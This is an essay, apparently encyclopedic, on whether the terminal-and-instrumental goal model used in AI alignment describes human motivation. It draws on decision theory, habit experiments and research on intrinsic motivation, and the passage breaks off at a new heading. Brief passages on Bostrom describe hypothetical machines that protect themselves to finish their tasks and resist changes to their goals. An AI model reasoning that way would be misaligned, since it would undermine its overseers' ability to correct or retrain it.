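# How well the terminal-and-instrumental goal model of agents describes human motivation

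## Terminal goals, instrumental goals and what the model claims

A terminal goal, which philosophers call a final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because the agent expects it to lead to something else it wants. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have built a general model of agents on this distinction. In the model, an agent has a set of terminal goals, works out which means would serve them, and pursues those means for as long as they serve those goals.

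Most of these writers were thinking about machines, and they borrowed heavily from economics and decision theory. Humans matter to the subject partly because they are the most familiar intelligent agents, so a general model of agents should help explain their behavior. They also matter because any proposal for teaching machines what people want needs an account of what it means for a person to want something.

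The model is still common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on people's preferences instead. They trace this habit to economic theory, in which a rational agent maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) restates the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals largely in its old form, and adds that philosophers will name different terminal goals, as when a hedonist may name happiness and a deontologist may name following a moral law.

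### From a chocolate trip to a formula

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, illustrated the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone who wants chocolate plans to drive to a supermarket that has it. They need a key to open the car door and get in, so they put the car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket. They take the keys out again, because they wanted the keys, the open door and the drive only as steps towards getting chocolate. They still want chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza for delivery instead.

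Yudkowsky then set the idea out as a decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome for each action. The system scores an action by its expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome, given the action)

The system then picks the action with the highest score. In Yudkowsky's example, a person's sister has pneumonia, and the choice is whether to give her penicillin. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. Her probability of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving the drug therefore scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3, so the system gives her the penicillin.

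Any two numbers can represent a preference between two outcomes, as long as the preferred outcome gets the higher number. A third outcome's place on the scale has to be measured, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff is assigned a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. Only the relative distances between the numbers matter, so multiplying them all by four and adding one would describe the same traveller equally well.

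In this system, only outcomes have utilities, and penicillin matters only through its effect on their probabilities. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two sets of probabilities would swap, so withholding the drug would score 0.9 and giving it 0.3. The person would then choose to withhold it, although they would still care about the same things. This is what Yudkowsky means when he says that, for a given utility function, instrumental value depends strictly on beliefs of fact.

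The bare formula has no instrumental goals, because each action leads directly to a final outcome. They reappear when an agent has to plan. With ten possible acts at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to score, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. A planner can avoid most of this work where the world is regular. If a state B tends to lead to C however the agent reaches B, the planner can first look for a way to reach B and treat B as worth having. Yudkowsky calls the resulting instrumental value an aid to efficient computation, which the agent should drop wherever the regularity fails. For example, a person who needs to be inside a car does not tear the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would also be a way to get in.

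The distinction between utility and expected utility also answers a familiar argument about selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants her own happiness. When told that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of trucks, the philosopher replies that such a mother must have attached a feeling of importance to that decision. Yudkowsky objects that this changes the subject from which outcomes she values to how strongly she favoured an action. People always choose the action that scores highest by their own reckoning, so the philosopher's reply doesn't show which outcome she wanted.

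### Final goals, reward and value

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the older term "final goals" and contrasts them with the instrumental or intermediary goals that an agent adopts to achieve them. A final goal in this sense can be anything, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. People often place final value on survival, whereas a machine might place no final value on it and still protect itself because it has to survive to finish its task.

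Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, makes a similar distinction between reward and value. A state's reward is what it is worth in itself, and its value is that reward plus the reward expected to follow. A visit to the dentist might have a reward of −2 and lead to future reward of 10, which gives it a value of 8. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat reward as primary, since without it there would be no values to estimate, but they add that sensible choices are based on value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use the reward function to express a person's terminal goals and describe a state with low reward and high value as an instrumental goal.

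Researchers do not always distinguish terminal from instrumental value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the AI literature sometimes uses "reward" for the intrinsic desirability of a state and sometimes for its usefulness as a step towards something else.

### The six claims

Taken as an account of an agent's whole motivation, the model makes six claims.

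1. Separation: a thing's worth in itself and its worth as a means are distinct quantities, and they add up. A walk to work has some worth as a pleasant half hour and some as a way of reaching the office, and its total worth is the sum.
2. Dependence: a means loses its pull when it stops serving its end. The car keys go back on the hook when the chocolate is gone.
3. Outcomes: terminal goals are results to bring about. Someone who wants a sister to recover wants a certain state of the world, by whatever route it comes.
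4. Context-independence: terminal goals do not change with the situation. A person who cares about the welfare of animals at the zoo cares about it just as much in the supermarket.
5. A common ranking: one ordering settles conflicts among terminal goals. Someone torn between a career abroad and ageing parents at home can, in principle, put every combination of the two in order of preference.
6. Fixity: terminal goals do not change over time. A person who wants above all to make music at twenty still wants it at sixty, though the instruments may be different.

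### What the formula requires and what writers add

The mathematics requires much less than the list does, and its firmest requirement is the common ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function can represent someone's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options, even if they rank equally. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Expected utility needs two further conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Preferences must vary continuously with the probabilities, and a preference between two prospects must stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third prospect.

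Completeness is the doubtful requirement. An example in the encyclopedia is whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. Many decision theorists think a rational agent need not make this judgement, as long as it could fill the gaps in its preferences without contradiction.

The formula implies that an instrumental goal depends on the terminal goal it serves, at least for an agent that recalculates whenever its beliefs change. An agent that stores its instrumental values to save effort, and is slow to update them, could keep pursuing a means for some time after the terminal goal is gone.

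The formula separates what an agent wants from what it believes, but it assigns one number to each outcome as a whole, without specifying how much of that number comes from the walk and how much from the arrival. Adding the two up requires a further assumption, which reinforcement learning usually makes by treating the value of a whole course of events as the sum of the rewards along the way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, are hard to express as a sum of this kind.

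The utility function takes outcomes as its input, but the formula implies the outcomes claim only if there are limits on what counts as an outcome. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) notes that the classic models of decision all place utility on consequences. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that if an outcome may be an entire history of the world, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Such a function can score each action 1 if it is what the agent would do at that point in that history, and 0 otherwise, so even a robot that only twitches maximises one. To describe an agent that steers towards results, a writer has to add the assumption that its utility depends on states of the world, and perhaps on fairly simple features of them. Some philosophers reject this assumption even for people.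 Hurley (2017), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, challenges the idea that every reason to act is a reason to bring about some state of affairs.

The same manoeuvre can be used to defend context-independence. Suppose a buyer compares two cars by speed, the second and a third by safety, and the first and third by beauty. The buyer's preferences may then run in a circle. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher John Broome's answer is to include the context in the description of the option wherever it affects how the buyer sees the car. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but the model then also fits an agent whose wants change completely from room to room. The more interesting claim, that the same few goals are at work everywhere, is an additional assumption. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, objects that an agent can care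 about dogs and diamonds, and plan sensibly to get more of both, without using one utility function in all contexts.

The formula describes a single choice at a single time, so it doesn't imply that an agent's utility function stays fixed. The case for fixity rests on a separate argument, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns, and he allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal so that others will trust it. The blogger nostalgebraist has questioned whether advanced AI would have fixed goals at all.

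### Three ways to read the model

Writers use the model for three purposes and often switch between them without saying so. The purpose determines whether evidence about people counts against the model.

The model can be taken as a description of how the mind works, in which people actually hold terminal goals and derive their other goals from them. It can also be used more loosely, to claim only that people's choices come close to maximising utility, and machine learning researchers generally add some noise. In the most common version with noise, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. At β = 5 a person facing the penicillin case would give the drug about 95% of the time. Noise accounts for occasional slips but not for errors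 that always lean the same way, many of which psychologists have documented.

A second use of the model is as a standard for ideal agents. Katja Grace sets out the reasoning in her essay for AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021): whatever an agent cares about, it does best to assign consistent numerical values to those things and maximise the expected sum. The usual supporting argument is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A can end up with what they started with, minus the cash. People who don't match the model don't refute it as a standard, since they are the ones falling short. The standard still needs a justification, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the one above, citing proofs that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such traps if they choose carefully.

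Bostrom uses the model mainly for prediction. If designers give a machine a stable goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. Even without knowing the goal, one may be able to predict some of the means, since his thesis is that agents with very different final goals converge on the same ones. Prediction requires the added claims, because a utility function that could fit any behaviour rules nothing out, and goals that drift or vary with the setting are a poor guide to what an agent will do later or elsewhere. It does not require the machine to have anything like a human desire, and Bostrom explicitly allows for systems too alien to have one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) remarks that the convergence scenarios tend to describe an agent as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans are not.

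Findings about human motivation therefore bear most directly on the descriptive reading. A shopper who hears the radio report and drives to the supermarket anyway is evidence against that reading. If the model is an ideal standard, the shopper has just made a mistake. The model's value for prediction depends on how often shoppers do this and whether anyone could have predicted it.

### Doubts among the model's own proponents

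The people who popularised the model did not think that humans fit it neatly. Yudkowsky wrote that the mind keeps track of its goals with a "rather ad-hoc system" that works, though not cleanly. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief to the person who holds them, and that person may take a moment to notice that they want even to reduce crime for the sake of something else, such as human lives and happiness. Yudkowsky calls the result a "mishmash of things-with-conditional-value". People probably do not store the full history of how they came to hold each value, so they have to reconstruct it by asking whether they would still want X if Y were gone, and they often get the answer wrong. Pleasure complicates this further, because eating chocolate and looking forward to eating it are both pleasant, in different ways. Yudkowsky defends the simple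 formula as a way to see how easy the distinction should be in principle.

*Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment researchers), goes further. It puts separation in doubt by warning that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. It also says that people's terminal values are often contradictory, which is hard to reconcile with a common ranking, and that they change over a person's life. Bostrom likewise remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

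## Where people fit the model: dropping a means when its end is gone

Experimenters can test the dependence claim by giving someone a reason to do something, taking the reason away, and checking whether the person stops. Yudkowsky expected that people usually would. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he reported rarely noticing people lose track of plans they had devised themselves. The experimental results mostly support this expectation, although habits are an important exception.

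### Outcome devaluation

A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing to get the food, or it may be pressing out of habit, because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a three-step test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, that can tell these two explanations apart.

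1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type of food that came whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, by pairing it with illness. They gave a control group an aversion to the free food instead.
3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer delivered any food.

In both of their experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

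The third step is essential because, if the lever had still delivered the spoiled food, a rat could have learned to press less by trial and error. With no food coming, the rat had to rely on what it already knew. To press less, it had to know that pressing produced this particular food and take into account that it no longer wanted that food. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. If the rats had pressed as much as before, this would have indicated a habit, a response that the surroundings trigger whether or not the animal still wants the outcome.

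Later experiments found both patterns in rats. After moderate training, rats press less for a food they no longer want, but after extensive training they often keep pressing. Habits form faster when rewards become available at intervals of time than when they depend on the number of presses. In one experiment, rats that had learned with a choice between two responses stayed goal-directed even after long training. An action can therefore begin as a means to an end and become a habit without looking any different.

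### Attempts to produce habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the test for 32 people in a brain scanner. Participants saw abstract images and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms or Fritos, which became available every ten seconds on average. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, while the other had six times as much practice over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the buttons for three minutes without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it at about the same rate as for the other snack, as heavily trained rats do.

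This result has been hard to reproduce. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments, two of which closely copied the snack task.

| People | What they worked for | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a mild electric shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
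| 72 | Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Pictures of coins worth points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points |
| 64 | M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

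None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the loss of the outcome. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points, while responses to the signal for the other wrist fell by 2. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to the loss than those with the least.

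The snack experiments gave less clear results, because participants kept pressing quite often for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. However, the 51 people in the last experiment also took a faster test, where the experimenters told them to respond only for the snack they still preferred. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than three times for the other. Instructions might also explain some of the original result. Participants in both later snack experiments heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food. In the original study, the three-day group had last heard this two days before the test, while the one-day group heard it the same day.

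*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) repeated the snack task with more than 300 people in five samples at four laboratories. The larger team included all three researchers from the original study. In every sample, people cut back more on pressing for the snack they had tired of than for the other snack, and the length of training made no significant difference in any sample.

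However, when Pool and colleagues looked beyond the averages and sorted participants by how much their behaviour had changed, they found that 94 had clearly adjusted and 212 had adjusted little or not at all. They suggested that many people might have formed a habit within a day, so extra training would have little further effect. They also found that people with low levels of anxiety and worry did become more habitual with training, whereas those with high levels seemed habitual from the start. They had not planned either analysis in advance.

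### Did the outcome really lose its value?

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of the 212 still had a reason to press. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned. They could have been saving snacks for later, trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing because they were bored. In each case, they would have been pressing for an end that the experimenters hadn't taken away.

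In their own version, 107 participants earned gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a payment, then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. The length of training again made no difference to how far people adjusted. This time 71 of the 107 adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. Strong adjustment was more common, though, after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), perhaps because those participants understood the task better. The link with anxiety and worry did not reappear.

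Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also went back to the data from the multi-laboratory study. People whose liking for the snack had dropped less tended to change their pressing less. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the correlation was only 0.20, so liking leaves most of the variation unexplained. A single rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants a snack, and some of the rigid pressing may still have been habit. In the money version, a message on the screen announced that the outcome had changed. That version is therefore good evidence that people can drop a means when they know its end is gone, but weaker evidence that they do so when nothing draws their attention to the change.

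Other methods have had more success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the test from the laboratory to a phone game, where longer training made people less sensitive to a loss of value. The more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. Researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in its first version and about 30% in a later one, and nobody has yet checked whether the task predicts habits in daily life.

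Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people fell back on a habit when forced to respond very quickly, but acted on their goals when they had longer to prepare. This suggests that practice does create automatic responses, and that people override them when they have the time and attention. It would explain why ordinary devaluation tests, which give people time to think, rarely detect the effects of practice.

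Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control over an ordinary one. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than others to keep avoiding a shock that can no longer happen. De Wit and colleagues think weak control explains this better than a strong habit does.

### Planning and stored values

Research on reinforcement learning offers a more precise account of how a means can outlast its end. A model-based system has a model of what leads to what, and uses it to work out what each action would achieve now. A model-free system does not look ahead. It stores a value for each action and adjusts that value after each result:

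new stored value = old stored value + learning rate × (reward received − old stored value)

Suppose pressing a lever for food has a stored value of 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The stored value rises to 0.6. This update takes very little computation, but the number contains no information about what the reward was. If the food goes bad, the stored value stays high until the animal presses the lever and gets a bad result. A planner can lower its estimate as soon as it learns about the food.

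Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task to find out how people combine these methods. On each of 201 trials, 17 participants first chose between two options. Each option led to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. At the second stage they chose again, for a chance to win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly so that participants had to keep learning.

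The informative trials have an unusual transition. Suppose option A usually leads to a blue stage and option B to a pink one. A participant chooses A, lands on pink, and wins. A model-free system becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because pink now looks better and B leads there more reliably.

The numbers show how the two methods can conflict. If every estimate starts at 0.5 and the win raises the value of pink to 0.6, planning gives:

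Planned value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Planned value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

However, the stored values are now 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so a model-free system would choose A, while a planner would choose B.

People used both stored values and planning. They were more likely to repeat a choice that had paid off, but it also mattered whether the transition had been the usual one. In the statistical model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planning. With those weights, the person in the example would score A at about 0.57 and B at about 0.53, and would choose A again even though their knowledge of the task favours B. Individuals varied a good deal, and only seven of the 17 clearly showed both influences.

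These percentages come from one task and are not a general measure of how much people plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) used simulations to show that planning does not improve performance in the original version of the task, so participants had little to gain from the extra effort. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that how much people rely on planning depends on the demands of the environment.

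The 61% also doesn't measure habit. De Wit and colleagues cite several studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task also adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, while their reliance on stored values (model-free learning) made no difference. The phone study, by contrast, found that model-free learning was linked to goal-directed behaviour. Stored values are one proposed explanation of how habits work, and the evidence for it in humans is weak.

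### When the shortcut fails

A stored value, much like an instrumental value in Yudkowsky's account, is a shortcut that an agent should discard when it fails. He describes noticing such failures as part of being efficient without being suicidal.

The human evidence supports the idea that people use shortcuts, but they must also notice when a shortcut has failed. A stored value doesn't include the purpose it was meant to serve, so a person has to recall that purpose and see that it no longer applies before responding. Most people manage this when the change is clearly announced and they have a few seconds to think, but they often fail when they are in a hurry.

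Even a goal-directed animal may act on an outdated estimate of its goal's value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press for food while hungry and were then tested when less hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state; otherwise, they kept pressing as if they were still hungry. The expected utility formula takes the value of each outcome as given, but an animal may have to learn that value and update it when its needs change.

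### How much of everyday action the model describes

Three days in a laboratory is short compared with the time people take to form habits at home. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254. Other diary studies have found that people's intentions are poor predictors of actions they have often repeated. These studies rely on people's reports of their own habits, which may be inaccurate.

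In a field experiment, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no difference to how much they ate. Cues can have a similar effect in the laboratory. When people can press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms, a picture they associate with popcorn makes them favour the popcorn key, even if they have just eaten their fill of popcorn. Without the picture, they adjust their choices to what they now want.

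The dependence claim therefore describes people well when they are carrying out a recent plan, or when they clearly learn that the purpose of an action is gone and have time to respond. A trip to buy chocolate is one example. The claim is less reliable for things people do often, in the same place and without much thought. Someone driving elsewhere on a day off may follow the usual route to work for some distance before remembering where they meant to go. The experiments do not show how often the claim holds in daily life overall, and the proportion probably varies a lot between people.

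Habits of this kind fit neither of the model's categories. A driver who takes the road to work out of habit doesn't value it for its own sake, and turns around on noticing the mistake. The drive isn't an instrumental goal either, because the driver doesn't currently want to be at work. It was one when the route became familiar, but the familiar surroundings can now trigger the drive without any goal. People do sometimes come to want an old means for itself, but that takes a new desire, and a habit can continue without one.

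## Activities wanted both for themselves and for what they bring

Many activities are both ends and means. In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sorts good things into three classes. People welcome harmless pleasures for themselves, and they put up with medical treatment, physical training and money-making only for what comes of them. They value thinking, sight and health for both reasons. Socrates considers this last class the finest and includes justice in it.

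People can want physical training for itself, although Glaucon treated it as a chore. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes someone who wakes up wanting to run two miles. The runner may want just to be out running, to be healthy, or both. Schmidtz also describes a relation that Glaucon left out. For someone who wants aerobic exercise, running two miles is itself getting exercise, rather than a step that leads to it. Schmidtz calls the run a constitutive end in that case.

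### Adding two terms

The model gives mixed activities two terms, as the separation claim implies it can. Suppose a run is worth 3 to someone in itself and 5 for their health, with 4 subtracted for time and effort. Staying at home scores 0.

Worth of the run = 3 + 5 − 4 = 4

The person therefore runs. Now suppose a free pill gives the same health benefits. The run no longer adds to the person's health, so it scores 3 − 4 = −1, and they stay at home even though they enjoy running as much as ever. If there is no pill and a sponsor offers a payment worth 2, the run scores 6. When the payment stops, the score goes back to 4. No payment should make the run less attractive, either while it lasts or afterwards.

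In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the economist Murray Rothbard replies to critics who object that means and ends are often fused. He thought the model only had to count both reasons when a man works at a job for the pay and also because he enjoys the work or the location. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, find the same reasoning in schools and workplaces, which offer grades, bonuses and promotions on top of whatever interest people already have. The assumption is that people who have one reason to do something should do it more reliably if they are given a second.

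### When a reward makes an activity less attractive

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci paid college students to solve puzzles they enjoyed. Paying them made them less interested in the puzzles once the money stopped. Two years later, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery school children who liked to draw a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon. These children drew for the award, but later, when they expected no further award, they drew less than children who had never had one. Children who received the same award as a surprise did not lose interest.

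In the example of the run, withdrawing the payment returns the run to its original score. But the children's interest in drawing fell below what it would have been without the reward. Psychologists call this drop the overjustification effect, and economists call it crowding out.

An extra benefit can also reduce interest while it is still on offer, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the two kinds of value simply add up. Fishbach and Woolley review several examples in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*. Children aged three to five ate less of a snack, such as carrots or crackers, when experimenters told them it would also help them read or count. In a study of college cafeterias, people ate almost 30% less of a dish when it was labelled "Healthy Choice Turnips" than when the label described its herb, honey and balsamic glaze. Penalties can also backfire, as when daycare centres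 began to fine parents for late pickup and more parents came late. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski suggest that the fine turned lateness into something parents could pay for, which weakened the social pressure to be on time.

Researchers disagree about how common such effects are. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments. They found that when people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, they later chose to spend less time on an interesting activity, whereas praise made them spend more. Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger argued that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid, and that some rewards increase interest.

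The two sides also emphasised different measurements. A reward can improve performance while it is available and still reduce what people do once it has gone. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski cite a 2014 meta-analysis which found that rewards can improve performance even when people already enjoy the work, but they note that it doesn't establish whether the rewards increased the enjoyment or just gave people another reason to work. Timing matters too. In one experiment that Fishbach and Woolley describe, people eased off briefly, apparently because they felt they had earned a break, and then worked as hard as before.

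### The West Point cadets

The decision to attend West Point, the US military academy, has much higher stakes than doing a puzzle or a drawing. Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues (2014) examined the motives of 11,320 cadets there and followed what happened to them. Some had only internal motives, such as a wish to develop themselves. Others also had instrumental ones, such as a wish for a better job, and they were less likely to graduate and become commissioned officers.

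If motives simply added together, we would expect the opposite, but the cadets' motives were not randomly assigned. Cadets who came partly to get a good job may also have had better offers elsewhere. If so, the dependence claim would predict that they would leave to take one, since the academy was no longer the best way to get a good job.

Other pairs of motives seem to reinforce each other. Firefighters who both enjoyed their work and wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Paid fundraisers with both motives made more calls in a week and raised more money. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that an added goal is more likely to help if it doesn't change the meaning of the original reason for doing the work. Helping people is closer to the point of fighting fires than getting a better job later is to the point of military training.

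### How a defender can answer

A defender of the model can reply that a reward also gives people information. Someone who hears that a task carries a bonus may reasonably conclude that it is dull, since otherwise nobody would need to pay extra. Woolley and Fishbach found that online workers made this inference, expecting to enjoy the next task less when they heard it would pay more. A diner might likewise take "healthy" as a hint about how the turnips taste. In both cases, people change their estimate of how pleasant something will be, but they may value pleasure as much as before.

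A reward can also change the activity itself. The children in Lepper's study drew less interesting pictures when they were drawing for an award, and perhaps had less fun. A defender of the terminal-and-instrumental model can treat drawing and drawing for an award as two different activities, each with its own worth.

Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the claim they defend. Suppose drawing is worth 3 to a child, and an award worth 2 reduces the worth of drawing itself to 1. The total is still 3 while the award is on offer, but only 1 once it is gone. The two terms add up in each case, but nobody could have predicted either total by adding the worth of the award to the original worth of drawing, because the worth of drawing in itself now depends on what else it brings.

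The reply about information also explains only half of the online workers' reactions. They expected to enjoy the better-paid task less, but once they were doing it, they enjoyed it more than workers without a bonus did. Fishbach and Woolley think the excitement of the bonus spread to the task.

### Means-ends fusion

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, try to explain both the losses and the gains. Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for the activity itself. Under their theory, means-ends fusion, an activity is intrinsically motivating to the degree that a person experiences it and its goal as one thing. They list four causes of fusion:

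1. Repeated pairing: the activity has often led to the goal. People who regularly exercise to relieve stress may start to feel calmer while they are still at the gym.
2. Uniqueness: the activity serves only this goal, and nothing else serves the goal as well. An author may feel that she truly expresses herself only when she writes.
3. Similarity: the activity resembles its goal. Cooking for a sick friend, for example, looks more like caring for someone than like earning a good reputation.
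4. Immediacy: the goal arrives during the activity or straight after it. Exercise that is energising now is more motivating in itself than exercise that only increases a person's energy months later.

An activity can be more or less fused with its goal. Fishbach and Woolley give the example of an employee who happily takes a report home to finish, but who also works for a salary that she thinks of as separate from the report. The degree of fusion can also vary between occasions. A person strolling through a park could hardly say what the stroll is for, but may be watching the time when crossing the same park on the way to work.

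According to fusion theory, any activity can be intrinsically motivated, whatever its content. Some other accounts define intrinsic motivation by its content, for example by tracing it to basic psychological needs, and hold that activities such as exploring or mastering a skill are especially likely to be ends in themselves. An employee may take a long, difficult course to qualify for promotion, and a traveller may get vaccinated before visiting a new country. The employee is motivated by growth and the traveller by curiosity, but neither does the activity for its own sake. A gambler, by contrast, can find the pursuit of money absorbing in itself.

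Some of the evidence comes from pigeons, which become visibly excited while they peck for food, as if pecking had taken on some of the value of eating. When Melnikoff and colleagues strengthened the link between clicking in a tile game and receiving a bonus, players found the game more absorbing. According to the theory, the children in the drawing experiment had been drawing to express themselves, and the award weakened the link between drawing and self-expression because the second purpose meant that link was no longer unique.

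In the running example, the pill would therefore remove the 5 points for health and might also lower the 3 points for running itself, because running would no longer be the only way to feel healthy. Repeated pairing has the opposite effect, because someone who has run for years may already feel healthy while running and keep going. The theory does not specify which effect would be larger.

Payments raise the same problem, since a payment can strengthen fusion through repeated pairing or weaken it by adding a purpose. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that rewards are more likely to do harm when the task is unfamiliar, when people would not normally expect payment for it, or when social norms are against payment. These conditions fit the evidence fairly well, but they are based largely on experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, so the fit is not an independent test of a theory from 2018.

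The theory also predicts that people will sometimes choose an activity that serves one goal over one that serves several, even when they lose benefits by doing so. Some people, for example, drive to work and use a treadmill afterwards, although walking to work would give them exercise, save money and pollute less. This may be because walking feels less like exercise when it serves several purposes. Someone who simply added up the benefits would be more likely to walk.

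### Results that matter only if they come the right way

Schwartz and Wrzesniewski think that research on intrinsic motivation has paid too much attention to enjoyment. They borrow the idea of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who used the word for a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Teaching is an example. A good teacher wants her pupils to learn, and this goal is internal to teaching. She may also like the salary and the long summers, but she could get those from another job. She cares a great deal about whether her pupils learn, even on days when she doesn't enjoy the work.

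People engaged in a practice care how the result comes about. A keen gardener wants a beautiful garden, but will not hire someone else to make and maintain it. Suppose the garden is worth 5 to this gardener and the work, which is tiring, is worth −1. Doing the work scores 4 and having someone else do it for free scores 5, so on these numbers the gardener should accept the help. A defender of the model can say that the gardener really wants a garden they made themselves. That is probably true, but then the value belongs to the work and the result together, and it is unclear how much to assign to each.

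### Keeping resolutions

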